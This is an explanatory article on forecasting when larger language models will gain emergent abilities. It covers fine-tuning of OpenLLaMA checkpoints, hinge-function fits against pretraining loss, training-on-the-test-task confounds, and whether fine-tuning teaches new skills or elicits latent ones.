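# Fine-tuning small language models to forecast when larger ones will gain an ability

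## The problem of forecasting an ability that no current model shows

Emergence forecasting is the attempt to predict, before a larger language model is trained, whether it will be able to do a task at which all existing models do no better than guessing. Language models improve smoothly at predicting text as developers use more computation to train them. But their scores on a particular test, such as arithmetic or exam questions, may stay at chance level over a wide range of model sizes before starting to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to forecast where the rise starts in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They trained small models further on the task itself, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and extrapolated from the results.

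### Loss, compute, checkpoints and prompts

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build this skill in pretraining, the long first phase of training. They run the model over billions or trillions of tokens and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

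Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, and the pretraining loss is the average over a great many tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model with a loss of 2.2 nats gives the correct token a geometric mean probability of exp(−2.2), or about 11 percent. At 1.8 nats, it is about 17 percent. Lower loss therefore means a more capable model, and small differences matter because each drop of 0.1 nats raises this probability by roughly a tenth of its value.

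Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It grows with the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. Because the loss keeps falling as training goes on, a single run can provide a series of models from weak to strong without any extra training. Snell and colleagues worked mostly with OpenLLaMA, an openly released reproduction of Meta's LLaMA models in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. For one of their tests, they used six checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, the earliest saved after 42 billion tokens and the last after a trillion.

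Two common ways to get a pretrained model to do a task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples into the model's input, followed by the unsolved question, and the model's parameters don't change. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. For a set of school mathematics problems, few-shot prompting might use six worked solutions, while fine-tuning might use several hundred. The forecasts are about what a future model will do with few-shot prompting, and fine-tuning is only a tool for making them.

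### Emergence

Most later work uses the definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), in which an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, the score for such an ability stays near random guessing up to a threshold, then rises well above random.

Arithmetic is the standard example. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores jumped at about 2·10²² FLOP, in the version with 13 billion parameters. For three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports an accuracy of 1 percent at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion.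 Over the same range, the models' general loss falls steadily, with no change in the trend where addition starts to work.

The threshold depends on the model as well as the task. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump in arithmetic only at about 10²³ FLOP, roughly five times the compute GPT-3 needed. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower such thresholds, and they declined to claim that any ability requires a particular scale.

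### Rising curves and flat ones

Forecasting a score is fairly routine once it has begun to rise. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of existing models and extends it. Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as a case where this succeeded across a thousandfold gap in compute.

When every model tested scores at chance, the scores give no upward trend to extrapolate. If four models of increasing size all score 25 percent on questions with four options, simple extrapolation predicts 25 percent for larger models too, which may be badly wrong. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, the largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3·10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance with one solved example in the prompt. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then scaled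 up PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, to 540 billion parameters and 2.5·10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute, and it scored above chance without any such redesign. But Wei and colleagues also list dozens of tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models were both still at chance, and a forecaster can't tell from flat scores alone whether an ability will appear with a similar increase in compute or require far more.

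Snell and colleagues defined this problem as a task in which the forecaster predicts the point in scaling at which few-shot accuracy will rise above chance. The forecaster may use only pre-emergence models, those whose few-shot score on the task is still near chance. In 2024, Snell and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing method for doing this. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, has since reported success with a different approach. Across 30 training runs of identical design, the moment at which one known internal component formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the runs acquired a simple copying skill, typically with a warning of about 15 percent of the training run. This approach works only if the forecaster already knows which component the ability depends on. Nobody knows this for exam questions or programming,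 so a method that needs only task scores can be used for more abilities.

### Why loss is the measure of scale

"The point in scaling" could mean a number of parameters, an amount of compute or a level of loss. Parameter count is a poor choice because developers train models of the same size on very different amounts of text. LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beats GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects. It also took less compute to train, so compute alone does not determine a model's score either.

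Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested loss as the alternative. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and ran the checkpoints through twelve tests. When they plotted score against loss, the three sizes fell on one curve. A small model trained for a long time did as well as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and each trained from scratch on varying amounts of text, showed the same pattern. Scores on eight of the tests improved from the start. Scores on the other four, including MMLU, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss had dropped to about 2.2 nats, whatever the size of the model.

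This lets Du and colleagues restate emergence in terms of loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. The older definition then follows as a special case. When the amount of training text is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size removes, and N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. If an ability needs a loss below some threshold E, then it needs at least N₀ · (E − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters, and a graph against model size will show a threshold there. For the forecaster the practical gain is large. If equal loss means equal ability, checkpoints from one cheap run can stand in for a series of separately trained models.

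The equivalence holds only within limits, because loss depends on the training text and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The losses of two model families are therefore not directly comparable. Du and colleagues place the MMLU threshold near 2.2 nats for their models, and Snell and colleagues place it near 1.81 for OpenLLaMA, but these figures do not contradict each other. Berti and colleagues describe a harder case from work by Elhady and colleagues, in which two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received further training in a new language, one with some English mixed in and one without. The two versions ended with almost the same loss on text in the new language, yet their test scores differed by up to seven percentage points. Loss is thus a doubtful basis for comparing models trained with different recipes, though it works well for models that share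 one.

### Whether the threshold is an artefact of scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task gives credit only if all five tokens of the answer are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its accuracy is about p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent, but the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that annotators had marked in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that small GPT-3 models that seemed unable to do arithmetic scored above chance once the test had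 enough questions to detect rare successes. On this account, forecasting such abilities poses little difficulty, since a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth score and convert it into accuracy.

Snell and colleagues replied with two tests on which a continuous score does not improve smoothly. They rescored MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and the curve still stayed flat and then turned upward. Du and colleagues had found the same on MMLU with two other continuous scores. The p⁵ argument hardly applies to these tests anyway, because the answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter, so errors don't compound over a long string of tokens. The argument does explain a good deal about arithmetic, but even there a continuous score may not be enough to make a forecast. Wei and colleagues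 saw the loss on the correct answers improve in small models while accuracy stayed flat, and could not tell from this at what scale accuracy would change. People also often need to know about accuracy itself, since a program that is nearly right may still not run.

### The hinge function

To forecast the start of a climb, one needs an exact definition of the start. Snell and colleagues describe the score of a model M by a function with a single corner:

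Perf = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score on the task, and L is the model's pretraining loss. B is the floor, the score from guessing, which is 25 percent on MMLU and close to zero on tasks where the model must write out a number. E is the point of emergence, the loss at which the score starts to rise. A is the slope, the gain in score for each nat the loss falls below E. The expression max(E − L, 0) equals E − L, or zero if that is negative. The score therefore stays at B while the loss is above E and rises in a straight line as the loss drops below E, which gives the curve its corner.

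On MMLU, with E at 1.81 nats and an illustrative slope of 100 percentage points per nat, models with losses of 1.95 and 1.85 both score 25 percent, even though the second is better. A model with a loss of 1.71, which is 0.1 nats below E, scores 35 percent. Because loss falls as models improve, a higher E means that a weaker model can have the ability.

Real scores do not climb in a straight line for long, and other researchers have found that an exponential curve describes the relation between loss and performance well. Snell and colleagues chose the hinge because it has a definite elbow, and they wanted to locate that elbow rather than predict how good the model becomes afterwards. Because checkpoints are noisy, they also ask for a probability distribution over E as well as a single best estimate. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports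 that abilities appear at different moments in training depending on the random initial parameters, and that larger models acquire them earlier and more often. The elbow of one model series therefore depends partly on chance, which is another reason to be cautious about single estimates.

The function also shows why a flat curve is so uninformative. Suppose the best available model has a loss of 1.9 nats, and it and all weaker models score at chance. Then E = 1.89 and E = 1.2 both fit the data perfectly, with any slope. The few-shot scores determine B and set an upper bound on E, but adding more models that score at chance would only make the estimate of B more precise. A forecast needs scores that rise as loss falls in these same weak models, and Snell and colleagues obtained such scores by fine-tuning.

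## How fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

### Earlier signs that training lowers the threshold

Extra training can bring an ability to smaller models, and researchers knew this before anyone used the effect for forecasting. Wei and colleagues wrote in 2022 that once an ability appears in large models, further research may make it available in smaller ones. One of their examples was following written instructions. The first attempt to teach this, by fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, helped only at about 68 billion parameters and made models with 8 billion or fewer worse. Another group soon induced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. After training on human feedback, OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT outscored much larger models in human ratings.

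In *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023), Fu, Peng and colleagues studied the whole scaling curve for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Earlier work had found this ability close to absent below roughly 100 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Google's FlanT5 models, which have 250 million to 11 billion parameters, on about 130,000 worked solutions that a much larger OpenAI model had written for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.0 to 13.4 percent in the smallest model and from 16.1 to 27.1 percent in the largest. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and Fu and colleagues suggested that chain-of-thought reasoning might not be an emergent ability.

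Fine-tuning also reduced the same models' chain-of-thought accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of 26 difficult tests, from between 26 and 42 percent to almost zero. A fine-tuned small model therefore resembles a larger one only on tasks close to its training. This hardly matters for forecasting, since the forecaster can discard the model after scoring it. A bigger drawback is that FlanT5's developers had already given it some reasoning examples, so its curve was not flat before the experiment. The results therefore show that fine-tuning can raise a curve, but not how far it moves a threshold.

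### The OpenLLaMA experiment

To measure how fine-tuning moves the point of emergence, Snell and colleagues needed a family of models that share a training recipe, and tasks on which few-shot scores are flat for the weaker models and rise for the stronger ones. They used the first version of OpenLLaMA, whose developers trained all three sizes on a trillion tokens of RedPajama, an open collection of text. Snell and colleagues chose four tasks on which the 3-billion-parameter model stays near chance throughout training, while the two larger models rise above chance before their training ends.

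| Task | What the model has to do | Solved examples in the prompt | Few-shot point of emergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | 5 | 1.81 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems, writing out the steps | 6 | 1.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | 7 | 1.83 |
| CoLA | Judge whether an English sentence is grammatically acceptable | 5 | 1.83 |

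The last column comes from fitting the hinge function to the few-shot scores of all three model sizes together.

Snell and colleagues then fine-tuned all the parameters of the checkpoints on each task. They held back a tenth of the training questions to choose settings such as the learning rate and, on most tasks, to stop training once a model no longer improved on those questions. On GSM8K the models learned to write out a solution before the answer, as in the dataset's worked solutions. MMLU has no official training set, so Snell and colleagues trained the models on its test questions and scored them on its validation questions.

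The graphs plot each fine-tuned model at the pretraining loss its checkpoint had before fine-tuning. Each checkpoint therefore has two scores at the same horizontal position, one from prompting and one from fine-tuning on the task. Any gap between the two curves comes from the fine-tuning, because both scores come from the same pretrained checkpoint.

### The elbow moves to weaker models

On MMLU and GSM8K, scores for both prompted and fine-tuned checkpoints are flat at first and then rise as the loss falls, but the fine-tuned scores start rising at a higher loss. Checkpoints that do no better than guessing when prompted score above guessing after fine-tuning.

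The earlier MMLU example shows how this helps a forecaster. With few-shot prompting and E at 1.81 nats, models with losses of 1.95 and 1.85 both score 25 percent, so the forecaster can't estimate the slope from their scores. Suppose that fine-tuning moves E to 2.01 and leaves the slope at 100 percentage points per nat. The two models now score 31 and 41 percent. The forecaster can calculate the slope from these scores and the models' losses, then extend the line down to 25 percent to find the new elbow, 2.01. This gives the whole curve for fine-tuned models, but the forecaster still has to work back to the few-shot curve.

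Even after fine-tuning, the weakest checkpoints stay at the performance floor. A checkpoint apparently needs some general competence before it can benefit from the fine-tuning examples, though less than it needs to benefit from a prompt. If a few thousand examples were enough to teach the task to any model, every checkpoint would rise above the floor and there would be no point of emergence to measure.

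Fine-tuning can move the elbow very far. On some tasks, even the 3-billion-parameter checkpoint from 42 billion tokens was well past the elbow after fine-tuning on all the data, so Snell and colleagues added up to three earlier checkpoints, going back to 10 billion tokens. On CoLA, fine-tuning on the full training set moved the elbow to before every checkpoint they studied. The earliest had received a hundredth of the model's eventual training, while the finished model was still near chance when prompted. Fine-tuning therefore made up for more than a hundredfold difference in training compute on this task.

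### Equal loss, equal movement

When Snell and colleagues plotted fine-tuned scores against pretraining loss, models of all three sizes followed a common curve on all four tasks, just as they did with prompted scores. A model with 13 billion parameters has more to adjust than one with 3 billion, but it did not learn more from the same examples when both started from the same loss. Du and colleagues had found that loss predicts few-shot scores regardless of size, and this result extends their finding to models fine-tuned on the task. A forecaster can therefore fine-tune checkpoints from one run of the smallest model, without fine-tuning the larger ones.

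The evidence is limited to plots with overlapping points for three models that differ in size by a factor of about four and share the same training text, with only one training run per size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that a model's random initial parameters affect when it acquires an ability, so one might have expected the three runs to disagree somewhat by chance. Their agreement is reassuring, but it can't establish that the same would hold for a model a hundred times larger.

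### More examples move it further

Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints on random subsets of each training set, some of them small fractions of the full set. On MMLU and GSM8K, the more examples they used, the higher the loss at which scores began to rise. On CoLA, using fewer examples moved this point back toward stronger models until it fell among the checkpoints, so they could measure it.

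Forecasting depends on this gradual movement. The elbow moves less when there are fewer fine-tuning examples, so a forecaster can measure it at several amounts of data and follow the trend down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. If any amount of fine-tuning moved the elbow by the same distance, the forecaster would need to know that distance already to find the few-shot elbow from the fine-tuned curve.

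That last step treats few-shot prompting as the limit of fine-tuning on less and less data. This is not obviously right, because a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Snell and colleagues found on MMLU that the number of examples in the prompt hardly affected the elbow, while even a very restricted form of fine-tuning moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did. The continuity between prompting and fine-tuning is therefore an assumption that only the accuracy of the forecasts can support.

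### Why the floor rises too

Fine-tuning also raises the flat part of the curve. On GSM8K, a weak checkpoint scores close to zero when prompted and slightly higher after fine-tuning, even if it is still too weak to solve the problems. Snell and colleagues believe this is largely because the model learns trivial features of the training data, such as how often each answer occurs. Always giving the most common answer in the GSM8K training set would get 2.6 percent of the test questions right. A prompted model has little chance of guessing that answer because it has seen only six answers, whereas a fine-tuned model has seen thousands.

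The same can happen on a multiple-choice test. If one letter is correct slightly more often than the others, a model that always picks it will beat 25 percent without reading the questions. CoLA is less vulnerable to this because its usual score is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a model's judgments match the correct ones. A model that always returns the same verdict scores zero.

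Fine-tuning can raise scores above the original chance level before the ability appears, because knowing the most common answer helps even a weak checkpoint. A forecaster who counted any score above that level as emergence would place the elbow of the fine-tuned curve too early. Knowing the most common answer helps a weak checkpoint and a slightly better one about equally, so the curve stays flat at its new height until the elbow, where scores start to rise as loss falls. Snell and colleagues therefore give the fine-tuned models their own floor when they fit few-shot and fine-tuned scores together.

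### The same movement across 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, found the same effect while studying why recent models beat older ones trained with as much compute. Among 56 openly available pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, those trained after November 2023 scored on average 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier models of equal compute.

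Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that developers had begun to prepare their models for such tests during pretraining. The developers of Qwen 1.5, for example, mixed instruction data into the pretraining text, and Meta chose the mixture for Llama 3 partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task". It differs from leaking the test questions, because a model can get better at multiple-choice questions without having seen any from the test.

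Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, so nobody could check this directly. Instead, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all 56 models the same preparation. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, on about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a percentage point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, and many rose from chance to well above it.

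They then tested the explanation by fine-tuning some of the older models on task data to recreate the gap. The fine-tuned models beat the untouched originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the lead of the newer models. When they fine-tuned both groups further on the same data, the lead vanished. This is good evidence that exposure to the task is enough to produce the difference, though it can't show what any particular developer did.

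To study emergence, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept only the models from before November 2023, 34 by their list, because these had probably had the least exposure to such tasks. They scored the models at several moments during fine-tuning and fitted a hinge much like the one Snell and colleagues use, with the logarithm of training compute in place of loss:

Accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c)

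Here r is the accuracy from guessing, C is training compute, α is the slope, and c marks the point of emergence. They also fitted a straight line and computed its R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Test | Task examples seen | Point of emergence (FLOP) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3·10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6·10²¹ | 0.80 |
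| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1·10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6·10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2·10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1·10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2·10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3·10²¹ | 0.86 |

The compute needed to rise above chance fell by a factor of about 23 on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. It fell gradually as the number of fine-tuning examples increased, consistent with what Snell and colleagues found for OpenLLaMA.

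Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe this as emergence gradually disappearing, while Snell and colleagues describe an elbow that moves. The two descriptions are compatible, because the elbow has moved to the edge of the range of models, much as it moved out of range altogether on CoLA. Pythia, a family of small open models, makes up the low end of the list, and only its two smallest members lie below the final MMLU threshold of 5.6·10²⁰ FLOP by the usual estimate of compute (six times parameters times tokens). Nearly every model is therefore on the rising part of the curve, so a straight line fits well.

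This evidence fills some gaps in the OpenLLaMA experiment. The list includes a few OpenLLaMA models, but most of the others come from developers who used different training text, so the effect doesn't depend on one developer's training text. The MMLU threshold also moved even though the fine-tuning data contained no MMLU questions, so memorised questions can't be the cause.

It also raises a doubt about what the MMLU threshold measures. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined ARC and HellaSwag, two tests on which scores normally improve smoothly with compute. Both usually use a "cloze" format, in which the model's answer is whichever option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the questions were rewritten in the style of MMLU, with the options listed and the model asked to pick one, scores stayed flat until somewhere between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP and then climbed.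 Converting MMLU to the cloze format made its scores rise more smoothly. So part of the sudden improvement on MMLU seems to come from learning to handle the format, which a model could do with almost any set of multiple-choice questions. This explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K, which has no options to choose from.

### A confound to remove or a signal to use

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite Snell and colleagues' work as a similar finding, and the two groups agree on the facts but disagree about what to do with them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat the dependence on task data as a confound. One model family may show an ability at a smaller scale than another only because its developers trained it on more text resembling the test. They recommend fine-tuning every model on the same ample task data before comparing scores. After this fine-tuning, performance becomes predictable from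 much smaller models.

That forecasts how well future models will do after specialised training, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think is the more useful quantity for some purposes, including safety. Snell and colleagues instead want to know when a general model will manage the task from a prompt alone. A single large amount of fine-tuning would remove the threshold they are trying to locate. They therefore use many smaller amounts, and from how the threshold shifts with each one they estimate where it lies without fine-tuning.

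Differences in how much task-like text models see during pretraining can still confound forecasts of emergence. Without fine-tuning, every Pythia model, up to 12 billion parameters, scores at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, while Qwen 1.5 models of similar compute do far better. After the same fine-tuning, the two families follow nearly the same trend. A forecast of few-shot emergence made from Pythia checkpoints could therefore be right about a larger Pythia model but badly wrong about Qwen, whose developers had in effect done some of the fine-tuning during pretraining. The OpenLLaMA experiment avoids this problem by using a single training recipe. If a developer adds more task-like text to the next model's pretraining, the ability will probably emerge earlier than a forecast from earlier models indicates.

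## Why fine-tuning moves it: new skill or latent skill brought out

Snell and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moves the point of emergence but could not explain why it moves. One possibility they raise is that fine-tuning hastens a change inside the model that more pretraining would have brought about later. Another is that fine-tuning only brings out a latent ability, meaning one that the checkpoint gained in pretraining but doesn't use when given an ordinary prompt. The difference matters to a forecaster because the fine-tuned model stands in for a future model that will be prompted without fine-tuning.

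### Prompts, prefixes and low-rank updates

To look for the cause, Snell and colleagues adapted the OpenLLaMA checkpoints to MMLU in several milder ways and checked where the elbow was each time. The mildest was changing the number of solved examples in the prompt. Scores began to rise at about the same loss with five examples as with none.

Snell and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which trains a few vectors placed in front of the input and keeps the model's own parameters fixed. The model processes these vectors as if they were words, but they need not match any real word, so prefix tuning is in effect a search for the best possible prompt. A trained prefix of eight vectors improved the scores of checkpoints already past the elbow, so the training did work, but it barely moved the elbow.

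Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does change how the model computes. It freezes the original parameters and adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + A · B

If W is a d by k matrix, then A is d by r and B is r by k, where r is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains almost 17 million numbers, while its rank-1 correction has only 8,192. A rank-1 correction can detect one pattern in the matrix's input and add one pattern to its output. Snell and colleagues tried ranks 1, 2, 4 and 64, and even rank 1 moved the elbow about as far as full fine-tuning. They had scaled the corrections to be about as large as the changes in full fine-tuning, so the low rank limited the variety of the changes, not their size.

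The elbow moved when the model's parameters changed, but not when only its input did. Snell and colleagues tentatively conclude that moving it may require parameter updates. However, the evidence against prompts is weak. Longer prefixes made training unstable, so a better-trained prefix might have had more effect. Nobody tried prompts with hundreds of examples either, and these would not have fitted within OpenLLaMA's input limit of about 2,000 tokens. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) offers a proof that a base model with the fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model. The proof assumes unlimited computation, so it has little bearing on a 3-billion-parameter checkpoint, but it counts against any claim that prompts can't, in principle, achieve what fine-tuning does.

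### How much a rank-1 update can hold

The rank-1 update has only one pattern per matrix, which seems far too little room for 57 school and university subjects. The update therefore presumably brings out something the checkpoint already has, though the result doesn't prove this.

But a rank-1 update is small only compared with the whole model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that LoRA at rank 1 still trains at least 3 million parameters in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At 16 bits each, that is at least 48 million bits. The MMLU test set, on which Snell and colleagues trained, has about 14,000 questions with four options each, so its answer key contains about 28,000 bits and would fit in an adapter of this size more than a thousand times over. Low rank is also often enough in practice. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report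 from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning and found that LoRA performs about as well in most situations where developers train a finished model further. If rank 1 is usually enough, its success on MMLU is weak evidence about whether the skill was new.

A better argument for latent knowledge is that Snell and colleagues scored the models on questions that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Learning the answer to a question about contract law doesn't teach a model anatomy, so a checkpoint that rises above chance on the new questions must get most of the facts from pretraining. Fine-tuning may still have taught it how to use those facts, such as how to weigh four options against each other. The argument is weaker for GSM8K, because a method learned from one mathematics problem can carry over to another.

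### Training far fewer parameters

More recent experiments have trained far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter contains. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to 50 percent of the gap between the pretrained model's score and the fully fine-tuned model's score. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. The share of the gap closed followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across several model families, sizes and kinds of task. A hundred parameters take up 200 to 400 bytes, about as much as two or three sentences of text. That seems too little to hold a new skill, but it might be enough for an instruction to use an existing one.

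Morris and colleagues got down to 13 parameters by sharing a few trained numbers among all the matrices of a model. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on GSM8K in two ways:

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with the right final answer more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, which Snell and colleagues used, the model learns to reproduce solutions that someone else wrote. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to absorb every detail of the written solutions, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. If so, neither the need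 for a large update nor the success of a rank-1 update shows whether a skill is new.

Their 13-parameter result doesn't apply directly to emergence, because the model already solved three quarters of the problems before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens successes the model produces on its own, and a pre-emergence model produces hardly any on GSM8K. Morris and colleagues also mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

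### Measuring what the model took from the examples

Counting parameters gives only an upper limit on how much a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a more direct measure. The model goes through the n training examples in order, and each answer costs it a loss ℓ before it trains on that example. The excess description length, EDL, adds up how much worse these predictions were than those of the finished model on new questions:

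EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

Here L_test is the finished model's average loss per answer on held-out questions. For example, a model might start a four-option test by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and end at 1.5 bits after 1,000 examples. If it guesses on the first ten examples and performs at its final level from then on, the EDL is 10 × 0.5, or 5 bits. If its loss falls evenly over all 1,000 examples, the average excess is 0.25 bits per example and the EDL is 250 bits. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but in the second it absorbs fifty times as much information from the data.

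Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain why bringing out a latent skill should take few examples and teaching a new one many. If pretraining has left a model with a thousand candidate rules for a task, a single well-chosen example can rule out all but one. The example only has to identify the rule, not contain it. But if a task consists of many separate pieces that the model has never seen, training has to cover each of them. For n equally common pieces, that takes about n · log n random examples, or about 520 for 100 pieces. Until then, the model keeps failing on the missing pieces.

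*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper that applies this measure to real language models, reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. Its tests include arithmetic, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In controlled experiments, the difference depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

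By this standard, the OpenLLaMA results don't look like pure elicitation. Snell and colleagues found that the elbow kept moving as they added data, and even their smallest useful subsets often had a few hundred examples. If every checkpoint between the fine-tuned elbow and the few-shot elbow already had the full skill and fine-tuning only had to bring it out, a small number of examples should have moved the elbow nearly all the way, and thousands more should have added little. Nobody has published EDL measurements for these checkpoints, though the calculation needs only a test score and the losses from a first pass through the training data.

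### A skill may be latent only in stronger models

Fine-tuning may teach some checkpoints a new skill and bring out a latent skill in others. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 29 worked examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered much of the reasoning performance that normally takes expensive reinforcement learning. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models got better at predicting held-out examples, but their ability to solve the problems improved little or got worse. A rank-1 LoRA also produced large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model, so the larger model's advantage did not come simply from having more parameters to train.

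Morris and colleagues similarly found that larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95 percent of their best score. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) used a single graphics processor for less than a day to train models of at most 1.5 billion parameters to reason. Success depended on both the adapter's capacity and the starting model.

This would explain fairly well why the elbow moves gradually. A checkpoint just short of the few-shot elbow may need only a few examples because it already has most of the skill. A weaker one is missing more of the skill and needs more examples, and a very weak one can't learn it from any number available. On this account, fine-tuning with D examples works on every checkpoint whose missing part is small enough for D examples to fill, so there is no sharp line between bringing out a latent skill and teaching a new one.

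*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) offers some support for the idea that pretraining sets the limit. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models on each of 24 benchmarks. Among models without instruction training, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) before fine-tuning predicted how well they ranked afterwards. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of the pretrained model's inherent potential. But a model with lower loss could also learn new skills faster, so the result is also compatible with fine-tuning teaching new skills.

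### Learning the format

Fine-tuning might also teach the model how the test works. To answer an MMLU question, the model has to match the right option to its letter and then output the letter. A checkpoint might answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia and still fail the multiple-choice version because it can't connect "Canberra" with "C". This is a serious explanation for MMLU, given the earlier finding that changing the question format can create a threshold or make one less sharp.

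Several observations limit how much it can explain:

- Five solved examples in the prompt already show the format, yet they did not move the elbow. Merely seeing the format is therefore not enough, though a weak checkpoint may need training before it can use it.
- Donoway and colleagues expect a model to learn simple formatting within the first few examples, so that its benefit comes early and then stops. The elbow moved further with thousands of examples. Matching options to letters may be a harder skill than formatting in this sense, and may take that long to learn.
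- GSM8K has no letters to match, and its elbow moves as well. Fine-tuning there could still teach the model to write out its steps in a useful order, which is partly format and partly method.

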